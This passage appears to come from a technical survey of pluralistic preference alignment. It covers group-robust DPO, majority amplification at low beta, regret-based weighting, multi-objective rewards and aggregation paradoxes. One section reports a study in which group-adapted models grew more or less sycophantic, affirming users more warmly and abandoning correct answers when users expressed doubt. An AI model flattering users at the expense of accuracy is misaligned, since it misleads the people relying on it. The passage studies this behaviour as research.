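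For a test with real opinions, the researchers used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 data points per country. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country, listed the options and required a letter as the reply. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on each country's most popular answer to each question. They then built preference pairs in which the most popular answer always beat a randomly chosen other option, and compared ordinary and group-robust training on these pairs. Both used identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with the squared loss $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$.

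Over five runs, group-robust training reduced the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that had the lowest accuracy before preference training. The test sets were small, at a tenth of the data, or about 31 items for China.

Ramesh and colleagues say they aim to align the model with each country's distribution of answers, but their preference pairs don't contain those distributions. As with the adapters described earlier, a divided country produces the same kind of pairs as a unanimous one. The accuracy measure doesn't distinguish them either, because it only counts how often the model ranks the most popular answer above the other one. The simulations also leave out disagreement, since each simulated group always prefers the option with the higher reward. The experiments therefore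 show that group weights can help countries with a high loss, but they don't show how the weights affect a group whose members disagree.

The researchers also acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn, and that protecting the worst-performing group can reduce average performance.

Using the most popular answer as the label can also exaggerate differences between groups. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues trained adapters on such labels, using only questions where the groups being compared didn't all have the same most common answer. If 51% of men and 49% of women answer yes to a question, it is included, and the adapters for men and women learn opposite answers although the groups differ by only two points. If 95% of men and 55% of women answer yes, the question is excluded, although the groups differ by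 40 points.

### From a 60% share to 98% of the answers

Suppose the developer keeps every nurse's choice and fits the reward model perfectly. The score gap is then $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, which represents the split correctly. The policy still has to turn scores into answers. The best policy gives an answer probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If we divide the expression for $A$ by the one for $B$ and write $p$ for the share who prefer $A$, we get

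$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the first fraction is 1. For the nurses, $p/(1-p) = 1.5$. With $\beta = 1$ the odds stay at 1.5, and the policy gives the short answer 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $1.5^{10} = 57.7$, and the policy gives the short answer 98.3% of the time. DPO, which trains on individual choices without a reward model, has the same optimum.

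| Members who prefer $A$ | Policy's share of $A$, $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 75% | 63.4% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Setting $\beta$ to 1 works only when the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. If the starting model gives the detailed answer 90% of the time, the policy gives the short one 14% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 87% at $\beta = 0.1$. A $\beta$ of about 0.16 would produce the right 60% for this prompt, but prompts with different starting odds would need different values.

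Small values of $\beta$ also exaggerate the differences between groups. If 60% of nurses and 40% of patients prefer the short answer, the groups differ by 20 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially gives the short answer half the time to both groups ends up giving it to 98.3% of nurses and 1.7% of patients, a difference of almost 97 points. Auditing the reward model's scores would not reveal this problem, because the scores in this example are correct.

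Without any penalty, the policy always gives the answer with the highest score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states this as a theorem and calls the result preference collapse. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a milder version, in which stronger optimization concentrates probability on a few high-scoring answers and amplifies the majority's view.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) defines a policy as preference matching if it gives answers in the proportions that the reward model implies. One way to get such a policy is to replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers and maximize $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. The solution is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y))$, which gives the nurses their 60% regardless of the starting model. But this change removes the usual penalty's protection against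 strange answers. Matching is also undesirable when a question has a correct answer, so the paper recommends it only for matters of opinion or preference.

Ramesh and colleagues chose IPO for the country experiment partly because DPO tends to learn policies that always give the winning answer. IPO's squared loss has a finite target, but it can be very large. The experiment used $\beta = 0.01$, so for a pair that always has the same winner, the loss is smallest at $h = 1/(2\beta) = 50$, which multiplies the winner's odds by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With individual choices from a 60-40 group, the loss would be smallest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta) = 10$, which still multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Training may stop well short of these values, but better labels alone wouldn't have preserved the split at this setting.

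Amplification has a reasonable defence. If the policy gives every nurse the short answer, 60% get the one they prefer. If it gives the two answers in proportions of 60 to 40, only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ do on average. A developer who knows nothing about the individual nurse should therefore choose the majority's answer. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues similarly defend their focus on the most common answer on the grounds that a chat assistant takes one stance per conversation.

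That defence fails if the aim is to reproduce the group's spread of opinion, for example when a researcher uses the model to simulate a survey. It is also weaker when the same people get the answer they don't want every time. If 40% of nurses firmly want detailed answers, they get the wrong style in nearly every conversation, and a policy that asked about their preference could do better. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that training methods for diverse preferences can still fail to be pluralistic if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

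### When disagreement looks like poor service

Worst-group training compares groups by their loss, but some of a group's loss comes from disagreement among its members, which no model can remove. If a share $p$ of a group chooses $A$ and the model predicts a share $q$, the average loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$. This loss is smallest when $q = p$, and that minimum is higher the more evenly the group splits.

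| | United group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Members' actual split | 95–5 | 55–45 |
| Model's prediction | 60–40 | 55–45 |
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Avoidable loss | 0.33 | 0 |

The divided group has the higher loss and so gets the weight, even though the model's predictions are exactly right for that group and badly wrong for the united one. The divided group's loss is the largest in the table and is already as low as it can be, so improving the predictions for the united group wouldn't improve the worst-group objective. Even if the model predicted 51% for the united group, which splits 95 to 5, its loss there would be 0.68, still below the divided group's.

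The weights can change quickly. In their simulations of group-robust DPO, Ramesh and colleagues used a step size $\eta$ of 0.5. If the two groups are equally large, their losses stay as in the table, and each group comes up 25 times in 50 steps, the united group's share of the weight falls from a half to about 2%. In practice, the model would learn something about the united group before its weight shrank, so this example illustrates the danger but is not a forecast. The country experiment couldn't reveal the problem because its labels left no disagreement within a country.

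Extra training can't improve predictions that are already right, but a large network can still reduce its training loss by memorizing which answer each rater chose. It may then make confident predictions about new pairs where the group is split.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gap between training and test performance in image and text classifiers. Its method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest. On photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group's test data. Stopping training early raised that accuracy to 88.3% for group DRO but lowered it to 25.0% for ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect.

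They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples. The adjustment corrects for a group's size but not for how much its members disagree.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested what happens when one group has noisier labels. They trained a simple classifier on three groups with 450, 450 and 100 examples. All three followed the same rule, but the researchers flipped 20% of the first group's training labels at random. That group's loss stayed the highest, so group DRO ended up training on it alone. On clean test data, group DRO's worst-group loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their proposed alternative. An experiment with images of handwritten digits and a larger network showed the same trend.

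The flipped labels in this experiment were errors, but a nurse's preference for the detailed answer is not. The comparison still supports the claim that the weight goes to groups with unavoidable loss, since a loss doesn't depend on why labels conflict. It is weaker evidence about how much harm follows, because the three groups shared one rule. The clean groups' labels would therefore have helped the noisy group too, which may not be true when groups have different preferences.

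Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that methods that use high loss to find neglected examples also pick up mislabelled ones. They describe noise concentrated in minority subgroups as an overlooked cause of failure. Their remedy compares the training data with a small, correctly labelled validation set. Such a set is hard to supply for preferences, because the group may not agree on which label is correct.

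In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to classify messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller Llama models by an average of 1.9 points on the main categories. The groups were kinds of message, not kinds of people. The researchers attribute the drop to several features of group DRO, including weights that react to chance variation between batches. Their version smooths the losses over time and adds weight only to groups that remain difficult. That should help with temporary noise, but a group whose members disagree remains difficult however long training continues.

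### Measuring a group against its own best score

An obvious fix is to subtract the loss no model could avoid. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) minimizes the largest regret, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss any available model achieves for that group. In the table above, the united group's regret is 0.33 and the divided group's is 0, so the united group gets the weight.

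Their example uses squared error. One group always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, coin-toss group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, which lowers the coin-toss group's loss by 0.03 but makes the constant group much worse off. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) makes the same criticism of group DRO, which minimizes the largest loss without subtracting each group's lowest possible loss.

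That lowest loss is hard to find. When several raters judge each pair, a developer can estimate it from their observed split, but small panels underestimate it. Four raters from a 60-40 group all agree 15.5% of the time, in which case the estimate is zero. On average, four raters give an estimate of 0.52 when the true value is 0.67, so even a perfectly modelled group seems to have 0.15 of avoidable loss. With one label per pair, the developer could instead train a separate model for each group and use its loss on new data as the benchmark. A small group provides little training data, so the benchmark is least reliable for the groups that worst-group training should protect. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) offers another method that adapts to unknown noise levels.

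Minimizing the largest regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, the first model gives the first group a loss of 0.5 and the second group a loss of 0.9. The second model gives the first group very slightly more than 0.5 and the second group 0.4, so it seems clearly better overall. But a third model would give the first group a loss of 0 and the second group a loss of 1, so the first group's regret is about 0.5 under either of the other two. Minimizing the largest regret then selects the first model, under which the first group's loss is negligibly lower than under the second model and the second group's is 0.5 higher.

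Even a regret of zero means only that the model predicts the group's choices well. If a group of nurses is split evenly between two firmly opposed camps, a model that predicts an even split has zero regret, but any single answer disappoints one camp. A developer who cares about that has to consider the members' welfare as well as how well the model predicts their choices. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) derives bounds on each group's welfare that hold however members' preferences vary, provided that each member follows their own Bradley-Terry model.

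Ramesh and colleagues propose a simpler compromise, which mixes the average loss with the worst:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

The developer has to choose the fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, the united group keeps at least a quarter of the total weight even if the divided group always has the highest loss. This keeps the united group in training without an estimate of the lowest possible loss, but the divided group can still get up to three quarters of the weight for no good reason.

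Piratla and colleagues' alternative trains mostly on the groups whose updates reduce the average loss of all groups. Learning from random label errors does little to help other groups, so the noisy group doesn't dominate training. Training on a minority that wants the opposite of everyone else doesn't help the others either, so the method could neglect that minority.

### Weighting groups by their past alignment

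Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a group's track record to set its weight. Their system is federated, meaning that each group keeps its preference data on its own computers. A central server sends out the policy's answers, each group returns rewards for them, and the server combines the rewards to train the policy. If $h_g$ is the group's past alignment score, where higher is better, its weight is

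$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/T\big)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\big((1-h_{g'})/T\big)}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

With two groups at 0.9 and 0.8, the group at 0.8 gets 73% of the weight and the better-served group gets 27%. A strict worst-group rule would give the better-served group no weight. The server combines the rewards of $n$ groups as $\log\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_g \exp(\alpha_g r_g)\big)$, where $\alpha_g$ is the weight of group $g$ and $r_g$ is its reward. When the rewards are similar enough, the server uses their plain average instead.

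The system copes with disagreement because of how it calculates rewards, not because it uses past scores. For each survey question, the policy outputs a probability for every option, and in one of the tasks the reward depends on how close these probabilities are to the group's distribution of answers. A policy that outputs 60-40 for a 60-40 group earns the maximum reward. If the reward were instead the share of members who agree with a single answer, a 55-45 group could never score above 0.55. A 95-5 group whose policy gives the majority's answer only 60% of the time would score 0.59. The formula that uses past scores would then give the divided group 60% of the weight.

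The method therefore needs each group's full distribution of answers. Srewa and colleagues get it from a predictor that extends Group Preference Optimization. They use the same predictions for the evaluation, so errors in the predictor don't show up in the scores. The prompts ask about "a typical group" without naming one, so the policy gives every country the same distribution, which can at best be a compromise between the countries' own distributions.

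In the published results, adaptive weighting has an uneven advantage over plain averaging. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to match distributions, using the Wasserstein distance as the reward, the average distance was 0.05 and the worst group's was 0.06 with either method. When they trained it to rank the options, with rewards for putting options in the right position, adaptive weighting raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst group's score from 0.47 to 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst group's score, but its results table lists that number as the average.

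The test for whether rewards are similar enough may explain some of this. Srewa and colleagues measure similarity with a fairness index, the average over questions of $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The server switches to the plain average once the index reaches 0.9. Two groups with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 have an index of exactly 0.9, so the adaptive weights can switch off while one group scores half as much as the other. The index also doesn't measure how high the rewards are. If two countries split 90-10 and 10-90, an output of 50-50 gets a perfect index because it is equally far from both.

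*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) presents a later version that raises the threshold to 0.99 and smooths each group's record over time. In tests on three models with up to 3 billion parameters and two opinion surveys, it improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28% over plain averaging. In most settings, it also achieved higher overall alignment than a worst-group rule. The experiments in both papers use only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers acknowledge in the first paper that its survey may have been relatively easy to fit for many countries at once.

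### What a correct average can hide

A model that swaps two groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example, can be exactly right about the whole population and wrong by 60 points about each group. The same can happen within a group. In the earlier example, 75% of emergency nurses and 45% of ward nurses choose the short answer, which makes 60% of all nurses. A model that swaps the two kinds of nurse is wrong by 30 points about each, and one that predicts 60% for every nurse is wrong by 15. Both are exactly right about nurses as a group, so checking each group's average can't distinguish the two models.

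Scores that count only the most common answer also fail to detect amplification. If nurses split 60-40 in favour of the short answer, a policy that gives it 60% of the time and one that gives it 98.3% of the time both match the majority preference. A developer can distinguish them by calculating the loss on individual nurses' choices. The loss is 0.67 for the first policy and 1.64 for the second, which is much worse than the 0.69 from predicting an even split.

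### Side effects of training on a group's views

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested whether adapting a model to a group also changes its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They compared each adapted model with the original on seven measures. None of the test questions mentioned a group, and the models with adapters received no group label, so any change had to come from the training.

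| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts about personal conflicts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | How warmly the reply affirms the author, how fully it accepts the author's account, and how much it hedges |
| 1,002 factual questions, with and without a hint of what the user believes | Accuracy lost to misleading hints, and the change in accuracy over all hints |
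| 1,000 questions, each followed by the user doubting the answer | The share of right answers that become wrong, and the overall loss of accuracy |

After DPO on Republicans' most common answers, all four models affirmed the people who wrote the posts less warmly. After training on Democrats' answers, three of the four affirmed them more warmly, and all four gave up fewer correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Warmth also tended to rise with the education level of the target group. The target group clearly affected warmth and the two measures that involve a doubting user. The other four measures depended more on the original model.

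These changes often ran in opposite directions within one model, so they cancelled out when averaged. The average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was about twice their net change. Of the 52 models trained with DPO, nine looked almost unchanged on average even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Plain fine-tuning on a group's answers made all 52 models hedge less, by more than a point on a five-point scale. DPO kept the style of the replies close to the original and matched the group's views better in 83% of the comparisons. The one-line group label also changed the models' behaviour, though it had hardly improved the match.

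Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. The models trained on Democrats' answers judged the people who wrote the posts more harshly than those trained on Republicans' answers did, but also affirmed them more warmly. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models learned a group's moral views and applied them to the posts, which is different from deferring to the user.

Disagreement within the groups could also have contributed. The groups may have differed in how often their members disagreed and in how far the most common answer was ahead of the next, and the study didn't control for either. The researchers also trained each adapter only once, so some differences could be due to chance. They suggest repeating the experiment with groups of randomly chosen respondents. If adapters for random groups changed as much as those for Democrats and Republicans, the demographic label could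 not explain the change.

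## When a group's criteria conflict

A preference pair records which answer a rater chose, but not which criteria the rater used. Suppose a patient asks whether she can stop taking a medicine that makes her dizzy. Answer $A$ explains how to reduce the dose at home, and answer $B$ tells her to talk to her doctor before changing anything. A nurse may find $A$ more helpful and $B$ less harmful, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on this pair.

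Two nurses who choose differently may not disagree about the same thing:

| They disagree about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One thinks the steps in $A$ are safe, the other thinks they are too fast | Medical evidence |
| Scores on a criterion | Both accept the facts, but one finds a plain warning helpful and the other doesn't | Perhaps clearer instructions |
| Weights | Both find $A$ more helpful and $B$ less harmful, but only one puts harmlessness first | Nothing in the answers |

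Some training methods handle facts separately from other criteria. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), for instance, combines objective correctness signals with subjective user preferences.

If people differ only in their weights, a reward model can use the same criterion scores for everyone and learn a few weights for each group. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) found shared dimensions with personal weights in judgments of faces and art. A weight estimated from a person's ratings of 40 faces predicted one of their preferences well ($R^2$ of 0.71), but it identified which of four groups they belonged to, defined by sex and sexual orientation, only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a crowd study of a job-matching system, found that priorities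 varied somewhat with demographics. Non-white participants were about 1.9 times as likely as participants overall to fall into one of the clusters. Neither study concerns language models' answers.

### One score per criterion

A multi-objective reward model gives each answer a separate score $r_i(x,y)$ for each of $m$ criteria. The usual way to combine them for group $g$ is a weighted sum,

$$R_g(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^m w_{g,i}\, r_i(x,y),$$

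where the weights are not negative and add up to one. The result is an ordinary reward, so a developer can train a policy on it in the usual way.

An answer can be ruled out without weighing the criteria against each other if another answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The answers that remain form the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the front the same way for policies. Switching from one answer on the front to another improves one criterion only by worsening another.

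A weighted sum can't reach every answer on the front. Add a compromise answer, $C$, which explains in general terms how people come off such medicines and when to call a doctor:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum, weights 70–30 | Sum, weights 50–50 | Sum, weights 30–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| $B$ | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| $C$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

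$C$ is on the front, since neither of the others beats it on both criteria. But whatever the weights, either $A$ or $B$ scores at least 5, so $C$ never has the highest score. On a graph of the two criteria, $C$ lies below the straight line from $A$ to $B$. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) reports that weighted sums find only the convex part of the front, the part that bulges outwards.

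The same survey describes an alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, that can reach every point on the front. It measures how far an answer falls short of an ideal score on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 9 on both criteria and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 4 for $A$ and $B$ and 2.5 for $C$, so $C$ is picked. Training is slower because the maximum isn't a smooth function.

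Defenders of weighted sums can reply that a policy may choose at random. A policy that gives $A$ or $B$ with equal probability averages 5 on both criteria, which beats $C$. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that if random policies are allowed, the solutions found with linear weights are enough, since mixtures of them cover the rest. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the geometric reason: the average scores such policies can achieve form a convex set.

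This is right about averages, but each patient gets only one answer. Under the coin toss, half the patients get an answer that scores 1 for harmlessness. A group that wants every answer to be tolerably safe can't express that through weights alone.

### When criteria really compete

Many pairs of criteria hardly conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on five criteria. They compared pairs of answers and, leaving out ties, counted how often the answer that scored higher on one criterion scored lower on another. They then trained policies on weighted combinations of helpfulness and one other criterion, and checked whether the policies scored higher than the starting model on both.

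| Criterion paired with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | All five |
| Coherence | 7% | All five |
| Complexity | 20% | Two of five |
| Length | 23% | Only the highest weight on helpfulness |
| Brevity | 77% | None |

For the training, they used a variant of DPO called MODPO. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the more helpful answer over the other, $m$ the gap between their scores on the second criterion, and $w$ the weight on helpfulness. If the policy is the best one for the weighted sum, then $\beta h$ equals $w$ times the helpfulness gap plus $(1-w)m$. The helpfulness gap is therefore

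$$\frac{\beta h - (1-w)\,m}{w},$$

and MODPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Each value of $w$ produces a separate policy.

A group that wants correct answers therefore doesn't have to give up helpfulness, and Tsoi and Dönmez argue that asking it to choose between the two would be misleading. Brevity does conflict with helpfulness, at least for these raters, who usually found the longer answer more helpful.

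Poor training can also create a conflict that isn't in the data. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following in only 16 to 19% of pairs. Yet every trained policy did worse than the starting model on the criterion paired with helpfulness. Some of these policies wrote answers about 970 words long, and nearly all of those answers repeated phrases. Blocking repetition cut the length by more than half and raised the scores on both criteria by 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale where the HelpSteer policies had scored around 0.7. The study used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, trained each policy once and scored the policies only with reward models, so the conflict rates are more reliable than the training results.

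### Winning every criterion and losing the vote

Suppose five nurses compare $A$ and $B$ on three criteria, and each prefers the answer that wins on more of them.

| Nurse | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Harmlessness | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | $B$ | $B$ | $B$ |
| 2 | $B$ | $A$ | $B$ | $B$ |
| 3 | $B$ | $B$ | $A$ | $B$ |
| 4 | $A$ | $A$ | $A$ | $A$ |
| 5 | $A$ | $A$ | $A$ | $A$ |
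| Majority | $A$, 3 to 2 | $A$, 3 to 2 | $A$, 3 to 2 | $B$, 3 to 2 |

$A$ wins on every criterion, but most nurses prefer $B$. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, present the same pattern with five voters and three political issues. They call this extreme case Anscombe's paradox and use Ostrogorski's name for a broader class. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the paradox as a difference between the result of combining the issues for each person first and the result of combining the people on each issue first. The paradox needs only two answers, whereas a majority cycle needs three.

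The order therefore determines the group's reward. Only 40% of the nurses' overall choices favor $A$, so a model fitted to them scores $A$ 0.41 points below $B$. But 60% of their choices on each criterion favor $A$, so a model with one score per criterion scores $A$ 0.41 points above $B$ each time. Because $A$ leads on all three criteria, no set of group weights can correct the error by making $B$ win.

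Nurses' overall choices are the better guide for predicting which answer they would choose. There is more reason to use their separate judgments of each criterion when a criterion is factual. If each nurse is more likely to be right than wrong about whether an answer is true, the majority's view on truthfulness is good evidence, and some of the overall choices for $B$ are based on mistakes.

The extreme case is probably rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* reports that it can't occur with two issues and that with three its probability stays below 2% in large electorates. Baharav and colleagues also extend a rule that excludes it whenever the majorities average at least three quarters. With equal weights, the rule holds because anyone who rejects the majority's package agrees with it on less than half of the issues, and everyone else agrees with it on at most all of them.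 If more than half of the people reject it, average agreement must be below $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac34$. Average agreement in the nurses' case is 60%.

Personal weights can cause a similar reversal with only two criteria, even when the model keeps the strength of each judgment:

| | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | $A$'s lead in helpfulness | $A$'s lead in harmlessness | $A$'s overall lead |
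|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 | +3 | −0.6 |
| Nurse 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +3 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |

Both nurses prefer $B$, but a model that uses the group's average scores and average weights ranks $A$ higher, because each nurse dislikes $A$ on the criterion she cares about most. If the nurses agreed on the scores and differed only in their weights, the model's lead for one answer over the other would equal the average of the nurses' leads. A developer who gives a group one set of weights should therefore check whether its members score the answers alike.

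### Mixing and steering criteria

Training a new policy for every set of weights is expensive. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, train one policy $\pi_k$ per criterion and combine the finished policies. The best policy for criterion $k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r_k/\beta)$. Raising each policy to the power of its weight $\lambda_k$ and multiplying the results adds up the weighted rewards in the exponent, so

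$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

is the best policy for the weighted sum. If nobody has specified weights, MPO looks for those that protect the worst-scoring criterion, as MaxMin-RLHF does for groups. This search samples answers from the starting model and adjusts only the weights.

As with groups, this rule requires the criteria's scores to share a zero point, so MPO subtracts $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\exp(r_k/\beta)]$ from each criterion's scores. Doubling one criterion's scores can still change which criterion counts as worst.

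The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and three criteria. The baselines were MaxMin-RLHF and Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the single-criterion models. Each policy's score was how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the starting model's, not counting ties.

| Method | $\beta$ | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |
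| Reward Soups | 0.5 | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| Reward Soups | 0.1 | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |

MPO had the highest minimum score at both settings, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it was still less helpful than the starting model. The win rates also look noisy. At $\beta = 0.1$, MPO gave the humorous policy almost no weight, yet it won 54.1% on humour, while the helpful and harmless policies it was mixing won 39.1% and 46.3%. MPO also still maximizes a weighted sum, so it has the same problem with compromise answers like $C$.

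Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, avoid both training and weighted sums with a method called few-shot comparative regression. It works in three steps:

1. For each criterion, a language model reads a definition, five similar examples with known scores, and all the candidate answers. It explains its reasoning and scores every answer.
2. The user or group has a target profile, which is a desired level between 0 and 1 on each criterion.
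3. The method picks the answer whose scores are closest to the profile in ordinary straight-line distance.

They tested it on 336 questions with labels for six moral values, such as care and fairness, and on 500 pairs from HelpSteer2 with its five criteria. The correct choice was the answer whose human labels were closest to the profile. The table gives the accuracy over 60 profiles for the moral questions and 50 for HelpSteer2, where guessing would be right half the time.

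| Test | Model size | Profile described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 3 billion | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral values | 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method beat the prompt every time, but it still chose wrongly in about a third or more of cases. The profiles were random combinations of levels, so the test doesn't show how well the method serves real people.

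Choosing the answer closest to a group's target profile can select a compromise. With a target of 9 on both criteria, $C$ is 7.1 points away, while $A$ and $B$ are each 8 away. But distance also penalizes an answer for exceeding the target, which makes sense for length but much less for truthfulness. The published version weights all criteria equally, and Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. A group that cares mostly about harmlessness can therefore set a target for it but can't give it more weight than the other criteria.

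### Groups and criteria in one model

A few methods model groups and criteria together. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) learned how Reddit communities weigh 19 attributes, including humour, politeness and values such as tradition. A large language model first rewrote comments to vary one attribute at a time, and small models learned to recognize each attribute from these versions. A preference model then learned how much attention to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments had more net votes.

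Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted the preferred comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier method. The larger benefit may be that developers can inspect the weights. The weight on verbosity was high on a forum where historians answer questions, and the weight on sarcasm was high on a forum about malicious compliance. In human validation, however, verbosity correlated only weakly with preference on the historians' forum ($r = 0.12$). Accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from a later period, so a community's weights may need regular updating.

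Net votes hide disagreement within a community. A comment with 60 votes for and 40 against has the same net score as one with 20 for and none against. PrefPalette learns what tends to win in a community, but its weights don't show whether members agree on those priorities.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give group $g$ the reward

$$R_g = \Big(\sum_i w_{g,i}\, r_i^{\,p_g}\Big)^{1/p_g}, \qquad p_g \le 1.$$

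The criterion scores must be positive and are the same for every group, but the weights and the exponent can differ between groups. With $p_g = 1$ this is the weighted sum. Lower values of $p_g$ penalize imbalance between criteria, and as $p_g$ goes to minus infinity only the lowest criterion score counts. With equal weights and $p_g = -1$, $A$ and $B$ each score 1.8 and $C$ scores 4.

Each group also sets a target for this reward, which is calculated from the policy's average scores. The algorithm looks for a policy that satisfies all groups or comes as close as possible. In each round it finds where the current averages fall short, turns the shortfall into weights, and combines single-criterion policies by the same multiplication as MPO. The theory also covers learning a group's weights by asking the group on which criterion two answers differ most and counting how often it names each one.

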